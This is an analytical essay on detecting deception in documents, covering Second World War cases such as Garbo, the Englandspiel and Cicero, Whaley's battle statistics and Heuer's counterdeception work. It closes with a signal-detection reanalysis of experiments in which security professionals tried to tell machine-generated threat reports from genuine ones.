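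According to General Alexander's despatch in The London Gazette, the Eighth Army sacrificed an armoured car containing a "going" map, which shows where the ground is firm enough for vehicles. The map marked very bad ground across the route the British wanted Rommel to avoid, and good ground up to the crest of the ridge and along it towards the railway. The despatch does not mention a corpse or minefields.

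Alexander believed the trick had worked. The two German armoured divisions turned north across very soft ground and attacked British tanks in prepared positions. General von Thoma, whom the British captured that November, told them the Germans had meant to go round the ridge to the north-east but had changed their plan because of the map. But von Thoma did not take over the Afrika Korps, Rommel's main German force, until mid-September, after the battle, so he was presumably repeating what others had told him.

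New Zealand's official history, Ronald Walker's *Alam Halfa and Alamein* (1967), gives good reasons to doubt him. Walker writes that the original German plan already had the two armoured divisions driving north over the ridge, while a lighter force made the wider sweep to the coast road. Unless the planners had already seen the map, it didn't influence their choice of the ridge.

Rommel had expected his attacking force to be in position by five in the morning on 31 August, but minefields, shelling and bombing left it scattered and well short. Four hours later he ordered an advance straight at the ridge. His tanks had started with fuel for only about 100 miles and had burned much of it overnight, so a shorter route was attractive. Some vehicles had already got stuck in soft sand, far from the ground that the map showed as firm.

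The map was only one of several lures. The British had set up two dummy tank brigades, hoping to turn any light columns north towards the ridge. They also sent real light tanks forward as a decoy, but the 15th Panzer Division did not follow them. In its summary of the battle, *Alam Halfa and Alamein* attributes the German failure to a lack of petrol and fighter cover.

The Germans probably believed the map was genuine, though the evidence is second-hand. It is much harder to show that the map changed where they went.

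From genuine British papers captured in the fighting of 3–4 September, German intelligence identified the units of a British brigade in some detail and put them in roughly the right place. But prisoners then gave Italian interrogators a wrong picture of the brigade's parent division, and the Germans continued to believe that an Indian division was in a sector where it wasn't. Hardly anyone remembers these documents, because the Germans read them correctly and nothing dramatic followed.

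### Garbo and the imaginary army group

Mincemeat and the map each depended on a single find, whereas Agent Garbo deceived the Germans for about three years. He was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard who loathed the Nazis and offered to spy for Britain in 1941. British officials in Madrid turned him away more than once. He then persuaded the Abwehr to send him to London as an agent, but went to Lisbon instead and made up his reports using a guidebook, newspapers and railway timetables.

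Pujol had never been to Britain when he wrote his early letters to the Abwehr in Madrid, and they contained mistakes. He could not add up his expenses in pounds, shillings and pence, and he reported that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. The Abwehr believed him anyway. These letters may be better evidence of poor German judgement than the papers in Major Martin's briefcase, because no British committee had polished them and anyone who knew Glasgow could have caught the mistake about wine.

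British codebreakers noticed German messages about this unknown agent, and in April 1942 the British brought Pujol to London. With his case officer, Tomás Harris, he invented a network of 27 sub-agents. He sent his reports by letter, and later by radio, to Kühlenthal, the Abwehr officer who also carried the Mincemeat letters to Germany.

Much of what Garbo sent was true, but usually harmless or late. He posted an accurate warning of the Torch landings, and the British made sure it arrived after the troops had gone ashore. The Germans regretted the delay and praised the report. In the early hours of D-Day, 6 June 1944, he tried to warn Madrid that the invasion fleet had sailed, but the German radio operator was not listening. By the time anyone answered, the warning was useless, and Garbo could complain about the Germans' slackness. A reader who checked his record would have found many true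 reports. Davis and Grabo told American military planners in *Deception* (1972) that a deceiver has to establish some credibility first.

The British used this credibility in Operation Fortitude, which aimed to convince the Germans, even after the Normandy landings, that the main invasion would come at the Pas de Calais. The Allies invented much of an army group in south-east England, the First United States Army Group, and put General George Patton in command. Dummy landing craft and false radio traffic supported several double agents' reports. On 9 June Garbo sent a long message arguing that Normandy was a diversion, since Patton's formations had not moved. The message reached Hitler's headquarters, where an intelligence officer wrote on it that it confirmed a view already held there.

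The German high command had ordered the 1st SS Panzer Division towards Normandy, and on 10 June it stopped the move. Garbo probably deserves some of the credit he usually gets for this, but von Roenne was arguing on other grounds for keeping forces back, and the officer's note suggests that headquarters did not need much persuading.

Some of the German error was the Germans' own doing. Bowen's CIA review of Anthony Cave Brown's *Bodyguard of Lies* repeats Cave Brown's story that the SD, the SS intelligence service, was halving von Roenne's estimates of Allied strength in England before passing them on. Von Roenne reluctantly doubled his figures to compensate, but the SD then stopped halving them, and the inflated numbers went through. Bowen adds "if true", which seems wise. If the story is true, German headquarters counted a large number of nonexistent troops because of von Roenne's doubling,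 in addition to those the Allies had invented.

Bowen also disagrees with Cave Brown's view that deception decided the outcome in Normandy. He argues that bad weather had made the Germans less vigilant, and that surprise is only part of winning a battle. He accepts that without the deception Allied losses would have been much greater and success would probably have come later. It is very well established that the Germans accepted Garbo, but the military effect is less certain, as it is with Mincemeat.

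### The captured radios in the Netherlands

The British made much the same mistake in the Netherlands. In March 1942 German counter-intelligence in The Hague arrested Huub Lauwers, a radio operator whom the Special Operations Executive (SOE) had sent to help the Dutch resistance. Major Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr had him keep transmitting to London under German control. The Germans called the operation the Englandspiel, or "England game".

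SOE gave each operator a security check, an agreed deliberate error to put in his messages. Leaving it out would warn London that he had been captured. Lauwers told the Germans about a false check and omitted the real one. He said later that he had also worked the letters of the word "caught" into his transmissions. The Dutch section in London knew that the check was missing but still told him to arrange a reception for another agent, whom the Germans arrested on landing.

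The officers had an excuse. Tired operators forgot their checks and bad reception garbled messages, so the officers accepted messages without checks because cutting off everyone who left one out would have meant abandoning some loyal agents. But that excuse became much weaker as more messages came in without the check. The problem also went beyond the Dutch section. In France in 1943, when another captured operator left out his check, London reportedly told him to be more careful.

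The Germans eventually ran more than a dozen radio links this way. They captured more than fifty agents, most of whom died, many at the Mauthausen concentration camp. They also collected the weapons and explosives that the British dropped for the resistance.

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, grew suspicious for a different reason. Agents working in fear and bad light made coding mistakes, and his staff could read some of their messages only after trying thousands of keys. The Dutch agents almost never made such mistakes. In his memoir, *Between Silk and Cyanide* (1998), Marks describes having a signaller end a transmission with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", a standard German sign-off. The other operator replied "HH" without thinking. Marks had trouble getting anyone to act on his suspicions. His is the only account of the "HH" trick, and he wrote it half a century later, but comparing the Dutch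 messages with those from other countries was a good test because it did not depend on what the messages said.

In August 1943 two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from their Dutch prison. They reached Switzerland in November and told the British that the whole network was in German hands. Giskes's team had already radioed London with the false claim that the two men were now working for the Gestapo. Their story helped to end the drops, but the British believed enough of the German claim to lock them up as suspected German agents when they arrived in Britain.

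### Cicero and Kolbe

In late October 1943 Elyesa Bazna, the valet of the British ambassador in Ankara, began selling photographs of the ambassador's secret papers to the Germans, who called him "Cicero". The German ambassador to Turkey, Franz von Papen, took the papers seriously and sent them to Berlin by special courier. The papers included a Foreign Office memorandum on policy towards Turkey and a list of questions that the British ambassador had taken to Cairo for a meeting with the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden. Later deliveries mentioned Overlord, the planned invasion of France.

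Officials in Berlin were much less convinced. According to Bowen, the SD, which was buying the photographs, did not believe the information and made no use of it. Ludwig Moyzisch, the SD's man in Ankara, mainly blamed the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who suspected a British trap. The papers were real, but Ribbentrop had reason to be suspicious, because a deceiver might have provided just such a source: a servant with access to the ambassador's safe who turned up uninvited and wanted £20,000 for his first films.

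It is hard to say how much Germany lost by disbelieving the documents. They named Overlord but not its place or date, so they would not have led the Germans to Normandy even if fully trusted. Von Papen made some use of them in his dealings with the Turks. Bazna also made a mistake, accepting roughly £300,000 that was mostly in forged notes.

After the war, some people still claimed that Cicero had been a plant. Cave Brown reports that Stewart Menzies, the wartime head of MI6, told him Cicero had been under British control. Bowen calls this story self-serving and finds it implausible that Britain would have leaked invasion papers just to impress the Germans with Allied strength. He accepts, though, that the British may have controlled Cicero towards the end.

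The Allies had a similar problem with Fritz Kolbe, an official in the German Foreign Ministry. In August 1943 Kolbe carried secret cables to Bern and offered them to the British, who thought he was probably a plant and turned him away. He then went to Allen Dulles, who ran the Swiss station of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the forerunner of the CIA. Dulles accepted the cables, which the OSS called the Boston Series.

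The CIA's *Memorandum for the President*, a selection of OSS reports to Roosevelt, includes the first batch of fourteen, dated 10 January 1944. That was more than four months after Kolbe's first material reached Washington, a delay the CIA's editor could not explain. The covering note describes "what purport to be authentic reports" and says an opinion will follow once officers in Washington and London have finished checking them. It does not mention that the reports might have been planted, although Allied counter-intelligence officers had worried about this.

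The OSS added what it could from other sources. One cable described a secret German radio transmitter in Dublin, which, according to a note, the Irish government had removed on 24 December. The British could also compare Kolbe's papers with German diplomatic messages they had intercepted. This was a much better check than judging whether the cables were plausible, because a forger would have had to know which messages the British held.

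By April the OSS was treating the cables as genuine, and the argument was now about what they meant. Dulles had just received another 400 pages, and he cabled Washington that they showed the "imminent doom" of German diplomacy. Headquarters asked whether he wanted to tone this down. He refused, citing similar reports from other proven informants. But he also warned that the German army was not close to collapse, and Germany fought on for another year.

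Authentic sources could also be wrong. In July 1944 an informant in Berlin reported that Germany would start using the V-2 rocket within 60 days. The first V-2s fell on Paris and London on 8 September, exactly 60 days after the date on the OSS memorandum. The informant also said the V-2 was radio-controlled and therefore more accurate, but a later report from Bern contradicted this. An officer who judged the source by that detail might have rejected a correct and urgent warning.

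Kolbe's cables also damaged Cicero. From the first batch, the Americans learned that von Papen had obtained papers from the British embassy, and according to the CIA, Kolbe's documents identified the spy well enough for the British to act. The Allies had been slow to trust Kolbe's papers, though they were genuine, while Berlin was doubting the genuine papers it had received from Cicero.

### Gullibility or weak discrimination

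| | Accepted a fabrication | Rejected or distrusted something genuine |
|---|---|---|
| German services | The Mincemeat letters, Garbo's reports, probably the map at Alam el Halfa | The Cádiz notebook, Cicero's photographs (in Berlin) |
| British services | The radio traffic from the Netherlands | Pujol's first offers, Kolbe's cables, the two escaped agents |

The pattern looks more like trouble telling genuine material from false than a simple bias towards belief. If the Germans had simply been gullible, they would have accepted nearly everything, and the right-hand column would be almost empty for them. More suspicion might have saved them from Major Martin's letters, but it would also have made them even less likely to use Cicero's papers. For the British, a stricter rule about security checks would have exposed the Englandspiel, but a general policy of distrust had already led them to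 turn away two of the best agents of the war.

That conclusion needs some caution, because good readers also make both kinds of error, though less often. A service is also made up of many people, who may disagree. Von Papen believed Cicero, but Ribbentrop did not, and Marks suspected the Dutch traffic while the Dutch section trusted it. A credulous Abwehr station in Madrid and a suspicious minister in Berlin could together produce the German row of the table, even if each judged fairly well by their own standards.

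The stated reasons for the verdicts, however, make it more likely that the readers were poor at telling forged papers from genuine ones. Hitler's headquarters welcomed Garbo's message because it matched what they already believed. SOE badly wanted its Dutch network to exist. Ribbentrop distrusted Cicero partly because the papers seemed too good to be true. These reasons have little to do with whether an item is genuine. If suspicion depends mainly on how well the contents fit the reader's preconceptions, forged and genuine papers will arouse about equal suspicion, and d′ will be near zero.

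A deceiver who exploits the reader's preconceptions can do worse damage. The British chose Greece and the Pas de Calais as false targets because the Germans already feared landings there, and the real plans did not match German fears as well. A reader who relies on preconception against such an opponent may find the forgeries more convincing than the genuine papers. d′ is then negative, meaning that the reader does worse than chance.

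The most useful checks in these cases relied on evidence outside the text. Marks compared the Dutch messages with those of other agents, and the British compared Kolbe's cables with intercepts. Warnings still helped only if someone acted on them. SOE itself had designed the security check that was missing from Lauwers's messages, but its Dutch section overrode the warning.

### Plants that nobody wrote up

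These cases became famous because something dramatic followed, so they are a poor sample of wartime deception. Bowen mentions about 36 subordinate plans within Bodyguard, the overall scheme that included Fortitude, and most readers could name one or two. In 1943 the Allies staged Operation Starkey, a sham invasion of the Pas de Calais. The Germans barely reacted, and the operation is much less well known than Mincemeat.

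Many failed plants must have left even less evidence. An officer who decides that a map is false may throw it away without writing anything down, and the deceiver may never learn whether the enemy saw through it or missed it. An officer who detects a plant also has good reason to keep quiet, because his side can then deceive the deceiver. Von Roenne suggested something similar when he proposed feigning worry about Sicily. Britain won the war, kept many of its deception files and eventually let its officers publish, so British successes are much better documented than German suspicions.

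This bias makes wartime readers look more gullible than they probably were. It may also exaggerate how badly they told forged papers from genuine ones, since correct judgements about either are dull. Walker's history, for example, has only half a sentence on the British brigade that German intelligence correctly identified in September 1942.

False rejections are probably the hardest errors to find. We know about the Cádiz notebook only because Allied intelligence happened to learn how the Germans had judged it.

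## What large collections of deception cases show

Many battles chosen by a stated rule give a fairer picture of deception than the famous cases do. In *Stratagem* (1969), Barton Whaley, then a political scientist at MIT, examined 168 battles from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. By 1979 he had expanded the collection to 232 battles from 20 wars, extending to 1973. A CIA-sponsored paper, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore* (April 1980), used the larger set to check some of the rules of thumb that deception planners relied on.

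The counts strongly favour the deceiver. They also prove less than they seem to, mainly because of how the battles got into the collection.

### How Whaley chose and coded the battles

Whaley worked from published histories and memoirs, before Britain and the United States had opened most of their files on wartime deception. His 168 battles include 68 strategic operations that involved surprise, deception or both, a list he believed was almost complete. He added 47 smaller operations of the same kind, and 53 battles that he picked because there was specific evidence of neither surprise nor deception.

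He defined his two main terms so that neither implied the other. Deception meant an act intended to mislead, whether or not it worked. Surprise meant a sudden military action that the victim had not predicted. Each battle scored from zero to five for surprise, depending on how many of these the victim got wrong: whether an attack would come at all, and its time, place, strength and style. The deception score counted the types of ruse the attacker used, such as dummy tanks, false radio traffic or planted rumours.

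Only six of the cases were already labelled as deception when he found them. So about halfway through the work, he began checking every report of surprise for even faint hints of deception, and then looking for independent confirmation. This is a sensible way to find hidden deceptions but a poor way to measure how well deception works, because it gave a second look to deceptions that succeeded and mostly missed those that failed.

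The collection also can't be used to estimate how often attackers achieve surprise without deception, because Whaley chose the 53 uneventful battles himself and could have chosen more or fewer. He warned that his battles were not a statistical sample, and he limited his analysis to totals, percentages and ratios.

### Magruder's principle

The CIA paper counted 131 battles in the larger set where one side was known to have used deception, and examined whether each deception plan fitted what the enemy already believed.

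| | Surprise | No surprise | Total | Share with surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fitted the enemy's preconceptions | 106 | 4 | 110 | 96% |
| Other plans | 17 | 4 | 21 | 81% |
| All plans | 123 | 8 | 131 | 94% |

About 84 per cent of the plans fitted the enemy's preconceptions, as Mincemeat fitted Hitler's fear of an Allied invasion of the Balkans. Those plans also led to surprise more often than the others. These figures support Magruder's principle that it is generally easier to make an opponent keep a belief than to change it.

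The principle is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. The comparison depends on 21 battles, including four failures. If three of those four had counted as surprises, the second figure would have been 95 per cent and the gap would have nearly disappeared. Even if the 21 battles were a random sample, they would be compatible with a true success rate from about 60 to 92 per cent.

Coders also struggle to judge whether a plan fitted the enemy's preconceptions, because they have to reconstruct what the enemy believed before the attack while knowing how it turned out. A surprised enemy was obviously expecting something else, so coders can too easily conclude that the deceiver played on that expectation. Whaley, who built the database, held a strong version of the principle before the CIA paper tested it. He argued in 1969 that a deception which played on the victim's preconceptions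 was absolutely secure, however much leaked out.

A more basic problem is that a victim can be surprised without having believed a planted document. In the 1969 data, the victim was wrong about the place of the attack in 72 per cent of surprises and about the time in 66 per cent. A commander who threw away a planted map but misjudged the hour of the attack would still count as surprised. Whaley also thought that a deception that contradicted the victim's expectations could work just by leaving him unsure, so the 17 surprises in the second row may have happened without anybody changing his mind. In 2007 he called his measure of surprise crude and added that surprise is probably never complete or wholly absent.

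Few of these deceptions involved documents. Whaley found feints in 49 of the cases in his 1969 study, dummy installations in 44 and planted rumours in 30, but fake documents in only 8. His percentages therefore mostly describe how well armies interpreted troop movements and dummy installations, which is a different skill from reading documents.

Later researchers have done little to check the data. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley named three substantial studies that had used his work, but he knew of no real attempt to replicate the collection. William Harris wrote a detailed critique at the RAND Corporation in 1973. Ronald Sherwin later reanalysed the strategic cases, and John Van Vleet reanalysed the tactical ones.

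In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington drew 40 historical battles at random and found that commanders used deception in 30 to 53 per cent of them, whereas earlier estimates had exceeded 80 per cent. The sample is small, and the true figure may be higher because minor deceptions are easy to miss in old records. Still, the difference suggests that earlier estimates depended heavily on which battles researchers studied. Skeffington's figure counts attempts at deception, whether or not they fooled the enemy.

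### Planted plans and lost plans

Among the 114 battles in his book that involved surprise or deception, Whaley found ten in which the victim obtained detailed documents about the attacker's plans. These ten cases more closely resemble the problem the German officers faced in 1943.

| | Believed | Disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| False plans that the attacker planted | 5 | 0 |
| Genuine plans that the attacker lost | 1 | 4 |

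The victims believed the plants at Gaza in 1917, Saint-Mihiel in 1918, Alam el Halfa in 1942 and Sicily in 1943, and the planted papers about a supposed Nazi redoubt in Bavaria in 1945. They disbelieved genuine plans before the battle of Warsaw in 1920, the German attacks on Belgium and France in 1940, and the invasion of Russia in 1941. The one exception was in 1942, when the Russians accepted a genuine plan for that summer's German offensive.

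With the small-sample correction described earlier, the readers judged about 8 per cent of the false plans and 75 per cent of the genuine plans to be fabricated. That gives a d′ of about −2.1, far worse than chance.

This number is almost certainly too extreme, because Whaley's count tends to leave out cases in which readers judged a document correctly. He counted documents only in battles that involved surprise or deception. A defender who believes a genuine captured plan will often be ready for the attack, and Whaley would then leave out the battle unless the attacker also used deception. Historians may also never have recorded some planted documents that the enemy recognised as fake.

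The ten cases are not all independent either. The entries for Belgium and France, both targets of the same German offensive, probably concern the same lost papers. Mincemeat and the Alam el Halfa map have already appeared here as famous successes, so they are not new evidence for the pattern. The evidence about the map is also second-hand.

I would therefore treat the count as a reason to worry about false rejection, not as a measure of anyone's skill. It at least lists the true papers that were rejected alongside the false ones that were accepted, which histories of deception rarely do.

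Whaley also concluded from these cases that a deceiver can reuse an old trick. Lieutenant Colonel Sekulich, a Yugoslav officer, had insisted that every deception needs new methods because the enemy will see through familiar ones. But an officer who knows that people plant papers still can't tell from that alone whether the papers on his desk are genuine. Mincemeat was a small variation on the haversack of false papers that the British had let the Turks find before the Third Battle of Gaza, and a Roman writer credits Philip of Macedon with a similar trick in about 340 BC.

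### Placement, feedback and channels

Magruder's principle is about choosing a story. Other maxims in the CIA paper are about getting it to the target and keeping it believable.

One lesson is that the target should have to work for the deceptive material, since people distrust what they get too easily. The Abwehr had to press the Spaniards for Major Martin's letters, whereas Cicero walked in and offered his genuine papers for sale. Effort probably also gives people a stake in the result, because an officer who has spent a week obtaining a document will be reluctant to report that it is worthless.

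This advice is useful to a deceiver, but it gives the reader a bad test, because a deceiver can easily add some difficulty and real secrets sometimes arrive through luck or carelessness. The haversack at Gaza, Major Martin's briefcase and the armoured car at Alam el Halfa all looked like accidents of war, as did the genuine plans that armies lost.

Another maxim is that accurate feedback from the target makes a deception more likely to succeed. A deceiver who knows whether the target believes the story can decide whether to leave it alone, support it through another source, change it, or drop it before it does harm. The British had this advantage with Mincemeat and Garbo because they were reading German messages.

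The tables in *Stratagem* do not test this maxim, and it would be hard to test with wartime cases. Codebreaking gave the British feedback, but it also showed them beforehand what the Germans believed, which helped them choose a good story. A count of successes could not easily separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of this earlier knowledge.

Jones's lemma is named after R. V. Jones, who worked in British scientific intelligence during the war. According to the lemma, deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information, but within limits, a deceiver who controls more of those channels is more likely to be believed.

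The first part follows from probability. Suppose each channel outside the deceiver's control has a one-in-five chance of exposing the story, independently of the others. The story survives *n* such channels with probability 0.8ⁿ, or about 33 per cent for five and 11 per cent for ten. A channel the deceiver controls carries no such risk, and the target may mistake it for confirmation, as the Germans could with the scripted cables about Major Martin's briefcase. But each additional controlled channel takes work and gives the deceiver another chance to contradict himself.

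Whaley's data give the second part some support. Attackers surprised the enemy in at least four of the five ways in 9 of the 16 operations that used five to eight types of ruse, but in only 9 of the 78 that used one to four. About 94 per cent of the operations in each group produced some surprise, so using more types of ruse was associated with more thorough surprise rather than a better chance of any. Even that link may partly reflect uneven records. Whaley admitted that in very many cases he knew only some of the ruses, and historians have probably found more of them for the most spectacular operations.

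### Why suspicion may not help

Forged papers can fool experienced officers, but Whaley and the former CIA officer Richards Heuer both doubted that advising officers to be more suspicious would do much good.

Whaley found that deceivers almost always succeeded, even against victims who were skilled at deception themselves. The British ran some of the best deceptions of the war, yet they kept preparing for a German invasion for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled it. Whaley thought reminders to stay alert were useless without instructions on what to look for.

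In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) explained the problem using experimental psychology. People tend to see what they expect, and they fit new information into what they already believe. They are also more confident in a small body of consistent evidence than in a larger body of conflicting evidence. A deceiver can provide that consistency, as Montagu and Cholmondeley did when they filled Major Martin's pockets.

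This makes the first part of Jones's lemma less reassuring for the target. More channels help the target only if someone lets the evidence from them count against the current belief. Heuer argued that targets usually explain away discrepancies, so leaks and uncontrolled channels are less dangerous to a deception than planners fear. Von Roenne explained away the news that troops supposedly bound for Greece were still in Tunisia.

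Suspicion can make this worse. Suppose an officer expects a landing in Greece and knows that the enemy uses deception. He dismisses a genuine report about Sicily as a plant. A forged letter about Greece then arrives, and he doesn't question it because it agrees with what he already believes.

Heuer warned that an analyst can explain away any evidence by suspecting deception. A lack of evidence for deception proves little, since a competent deceiver would leave none. The more evidence an analyst distrusts, the more he has to rely on his preconceptions, which the deceiver is exploiting. A general warning may make readers more likely to call any report deceptive (a shift in response bias, in signal detection terms) without making them better at telling deceptive reports from genuine ones, and it could make them worse at it.

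Heuer's argument is convincing and fits the wartime cases well, but he applied laboratory findings to military history and did not measure how intelligence officers respond to warnings. A warning might also make some of them check sources they would otherwise have trusted.

Even without deception, readers can learn to distrust a good source if the attacker postpones an attack that the source correctly reported. Of Whaley's 102 attacks that achieved surprise, 17 came after at least one false alert, compared with 3 of the 61 that did not achieve surprise. In at least five of the 17, some of the earlier warnings were correct when the source sent them, but the attacker then postponed. About 44 per cent of the operations that had a planned date were delayed. Several excellent sources, including the Soviet spy Richard Sorge, lost credibility this way just before they sent their most important warnings.

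*Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023) summarizes Heuer's later work, including his view that the mind copes badly with uncertainty, whether it comes from the situation or from a deceiver. His best-known remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst writes down several explanations, including deception, and looks for evidence that would contradict each one. This at least makes the analyst weigh deception against the other explanations.

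Whaley proposed that analysts map the enemy's fakes as well as its real forces, because the pattern of the fakes might reveal what the enemy wanted them to believe. Analysts who identified a dummy tank or a false camp generally used the finding to correct their maps of the real forces, and then forgot about the fake. In 2007, Whaley still listed testing such techniques against his database as work to be done.

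## Experiments asking security professionals to spot generated threat reports

In three published experiments, readers tried to sort genuine threat descriptions from machine-written ones, and each time they did about as well as chance. Two of the experiments tested security professionals, twenty in all. These two also counted how often readers mistook machine-written text for genuine and genuine text for machine-written, so the results can show whether the readers were too trusting or couldn't tell the texts apart.

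Security professionals mostly couldn't tell generated threat reports from genuine ones. But the tests used short, anonymous extracts, and a threat hunter who doubts a report at work has many ways to check it besides rereading it.

### Ten professionals and GPT-2

Ranade and colleagues ran the first of these tests in 2021. Their ten participants worked for US defence contractors and had two to thirty years' experience in security operations, averaging fifteen.

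The genuine texts came from the news site Krebs on Security, a public register of software flaws called the CVE database, and technical reports on persistent groups of attackers, all sources that threat hunters know well. The researchers cut each text to at most 500 words. To make a fake, they had their specially trained GPT-2 continue the first sentence of a genuine text.

Each participant labelled 56 texts, half genuine and half generated, as "true" or "fake", for a total of 560 judgements. Nobody saw both a genuine text and the fake that began with the same sentence. The participants worked alone, without search engines or other outside sources.

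| | Labelled "true" | Labelled "fake" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts | 206 | 74 | 280 |
| Generated texts | 220 | 60 | 280 |
| All texts | 426 | 134 | 560 |

The participants were right 266 times (206 + 60), or 47.5 per cent of the time. Someone who labelled every text "true" would have scored 50 per cent.

Ranade and colleagues report the 47.5 per cent, but in the same paragraph they give the accuracy as 36.8 per cent. This looks like an arithmetic error, since 36.8 per cent is 206/560, which counts the genuine texts that participants accepted but leaves out the 60 fakes they caught. Priyanka Ranade repeated the 36.8 per cent figure in a 2021 guest article for The CyberWire, *Misinformation risk and the security community*, describing it as the share of all samples that the group rated correctly.

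A group guessing at random would almost never score as low as 36.8 per cent over 560 judgements. If readers did score that low, their answers would still be useful, because reversing them would give the correct answer 63 per cent of the time. A score of 47.5 per cent is so close to chance that the answers are not useful even when reversed.

The study's best-known result is that the professionals accepted 78.5 per cent of the fakes. That figure is correct, give or take rounding, but it is misleading on its own because they accepted only 73.6 per cent of the genuine texts. They answered "true" about three-quarters of the time for both kinds of text.

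### Whether the professionals did worse than chance

Discrimination and response bias separate these two things. The professionals called 60 of 280 fakes fake, so H is 0.214, and they called 74 of 280 genuine texts fake, so F is 0.264. Then:

d′ = z(0.214) − z(0.264) = −0.79 + 0.63 = −0.16

c = −½(−0.79 − 0.63) = 0.71

The positive c means the group leaned strongly towards answering "true". Their d′ is close to zero, so they performed much like Anna, the invented reader who was at chance.

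The d′ is also slightly negative, which at face value means that the professionals found the fakes a little more convincing than the genuine texts. There was no strong reason to expect this, because nobody had tailored GPT-2's output to these ten people's preconceptions.

The result is also well within the range expected by chance. If ten readers called 24 per cent of the texts fake at random, they would be right 280 times on average, and their total would differ from that by 14 or more in either direction about one time in six. The 95 per cent confidence interval for d′ is about −0.39 to 0.07.

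These calculations assume that the 560 judgements were independent, which they weren't. Ten people made them, and several people judged each text, so one unusually suspicious participant or a few odd texts could shift the total. The true uncertainty is probably larger. The published table pools all ten participants, so readers can't use it to calculate that uncertainty or to check whether participants with decades of experience did better than those with only a few years.

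The professionals therefore probably did no worse than chance, but they can't have done much better, because even at the top of the interval, d′ is far too small to be useful in practice.

### What the fakes got wrong

Ranade and colleagues printed three of their fakes beside the genuine texts. The first is the description of the hacking group APT41 that gives the wrong nationality. The other two contain errors that a reader would have to catch in different ways.

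One generated report began with a Krebs on Security headline about SolarWinds, a software company whose products attackers had used to break into its customers' networks. In the genuine article, security experts took over an internet domain that the attackers relied on and used it as a "killswitch" against the operation. The generated text turned the killswitch into a "Killswitch Service" and attributed the attack to a flaw in Win32k, an unrelated Windows component. The attack was among the most heavily reported of its time, so a professional who had followed the news could have spotted these errors without looking anything up.

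The third fake described a flaw in a WordPress plugin called Quiz and Survey Master. According to the genuine record, the flaw affected versions before 7.0.1 and let strangers upload files and run their own code. The generated text named version 1.2.1 and a different kind of attack. Hardly anyone remembers the version numbers of WordPress plugins, so most readers could only have guessed. The one clue for a specialist was that the fake had the attacker setting a "CSRF token", which normally protects against attacks.

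In an article for The Conversation, the researchers described another fake, about attacks on airlines' real-time flight data. They worried that it could distract analysts from real flaws in their systems.

The test therefore mixed fakes that an expert could have caught with fakes that nobody could catch by reading. Unfortunately, Ranade and colleagues did not publish separate scores for the two. Missing the SolarWinds fake is more worrying than missing the plugin one, because even a skilled reader could not have caught the plugin fake from the text alone.

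The study's other observations suggest that the readers missed quite a few fakes they could have caught. Most of the generated texts combined unrelated products and attack methods. Readers still tended to accept such a text if its grammar was clean, and the fakes they caught had more language errors. They also tended to reject texts that gave little context. The professionals seem to have judged the writing more than the technical claims, although their fifteen years of experience should have helped them judge the claims.

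Fatigue may explain some of this. The 56 texts were up to 500 words each, or up to 28,000 words in total, and participants had nothing to gain by reading closely.

### Students and professionals in Kraków

The second test used a newer but still very small model. Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, trained TinyLlama on public threat reports and security blogs, using one desktop computer with a single graphics card. They recruited 11 cybersecurity students and 10 professionals with extensive threat intelligence experience. Each participant sorted 100 short texts, 50 written by people and 50 generated.

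The model again continued genuine passages, adding two or three sentences to the first dozen or so words of each. For the test, the researchers picked the most realistic results, along with human-written passages they considered representative.

Average accuracy was 49.95 per cent, about what guessing would produce. On average, each participant flagged 21.33 of the 50 generated texts as generated and accepted the other 57.3 per cent as human-written. Each also wrongly flagged an average of 21.38 of the 50 human-written texts, or 42.8 per cent.

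| | Ranade and colleagues | Pietrzak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 10 professionals | 10 professionals, 11 students |
| Texts per reader | 28 genuine, 28 generated | 50 genuine, 50 generated |
| Generated texts accepted | 78.6% | 57.3% |
| Genuine texts rejected | 26.4% | 42.8% |
| Accuracy | 47.5% | 49.95% |
| d′ | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| c | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The Kraków readers accepted 57 per cent of the fakes, compared with 79 per cent for the Americans, but they were more willing to call any text a fake, so they also rejected many more genuine texts. Overall, they were not much better at telling the two apart. They may have been more suspicious because people had come to expect machine-written text by 2025, or because the question was different. Ranade's participants chose between "true" and "fake", while the Kraków participants looked for texts that a machine had written.

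Pietrzak and colleagues also report how much the scores varied, and the variation gives no sign that the 50 per cent average hides a few experts who did well and a few people who did badly. If 21 people guessed on 100 items each, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the actual figure was 5.08. The best participant scored 61 per cent, and a group of 21 guessers would produce a score at least that high about three times in ten.

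Readers differed in how suspicious they were. The number of generated texts each reader caught had a standard deviation of 5.47, and the number of genuine texts each identified correctly had one of 4.99. If the two were unrelated, total scores would have had a standard deviation of about 7.4. It was much lower because readers who caught more fakes also tended to reject more genuine texts, with an implied correlation of about 0.5. A participant who caught 30 of the 50 fakes had therefore probably just said "generated" more often.

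With 21 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for average accuracy is fairly narrow, from about 48 to 52 per cent. The interval applies only to similar readers judging these same 100 texts, and other texts could give a different result.

The participants failed even though the texts could be told apart. Two of the four commercial language models that Pietrzak and colleagues tried sorted the same 100 texts far better than they did.

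### Whether experience helped

The professionals may have done slightly better than the students, but the published figures are not enough to be sure. Students scored between 40 and 56 per cent, except for one who scored 61. The professionals' scores fell into two groups, 47 to 50 per cent and 52 to 57 per cent, and most were above 50.

Pietrzak and colleagues do not give separate averages, but from these ranges the professionals' average must have been between roughly 50 and 55 per cent. Ten people who were guessing would usually average within about 3 points of 50, so an average near the top of the range would be evidence of a small real ability, but one near the bottom would not. Pietrzak and colleagues conclude that even experienced analysts cannot distinguish the two kinds of text. This slightly overstates their results, although even a professional who was right 55 per cent of the time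 would be wrong 45 per cent of the time.

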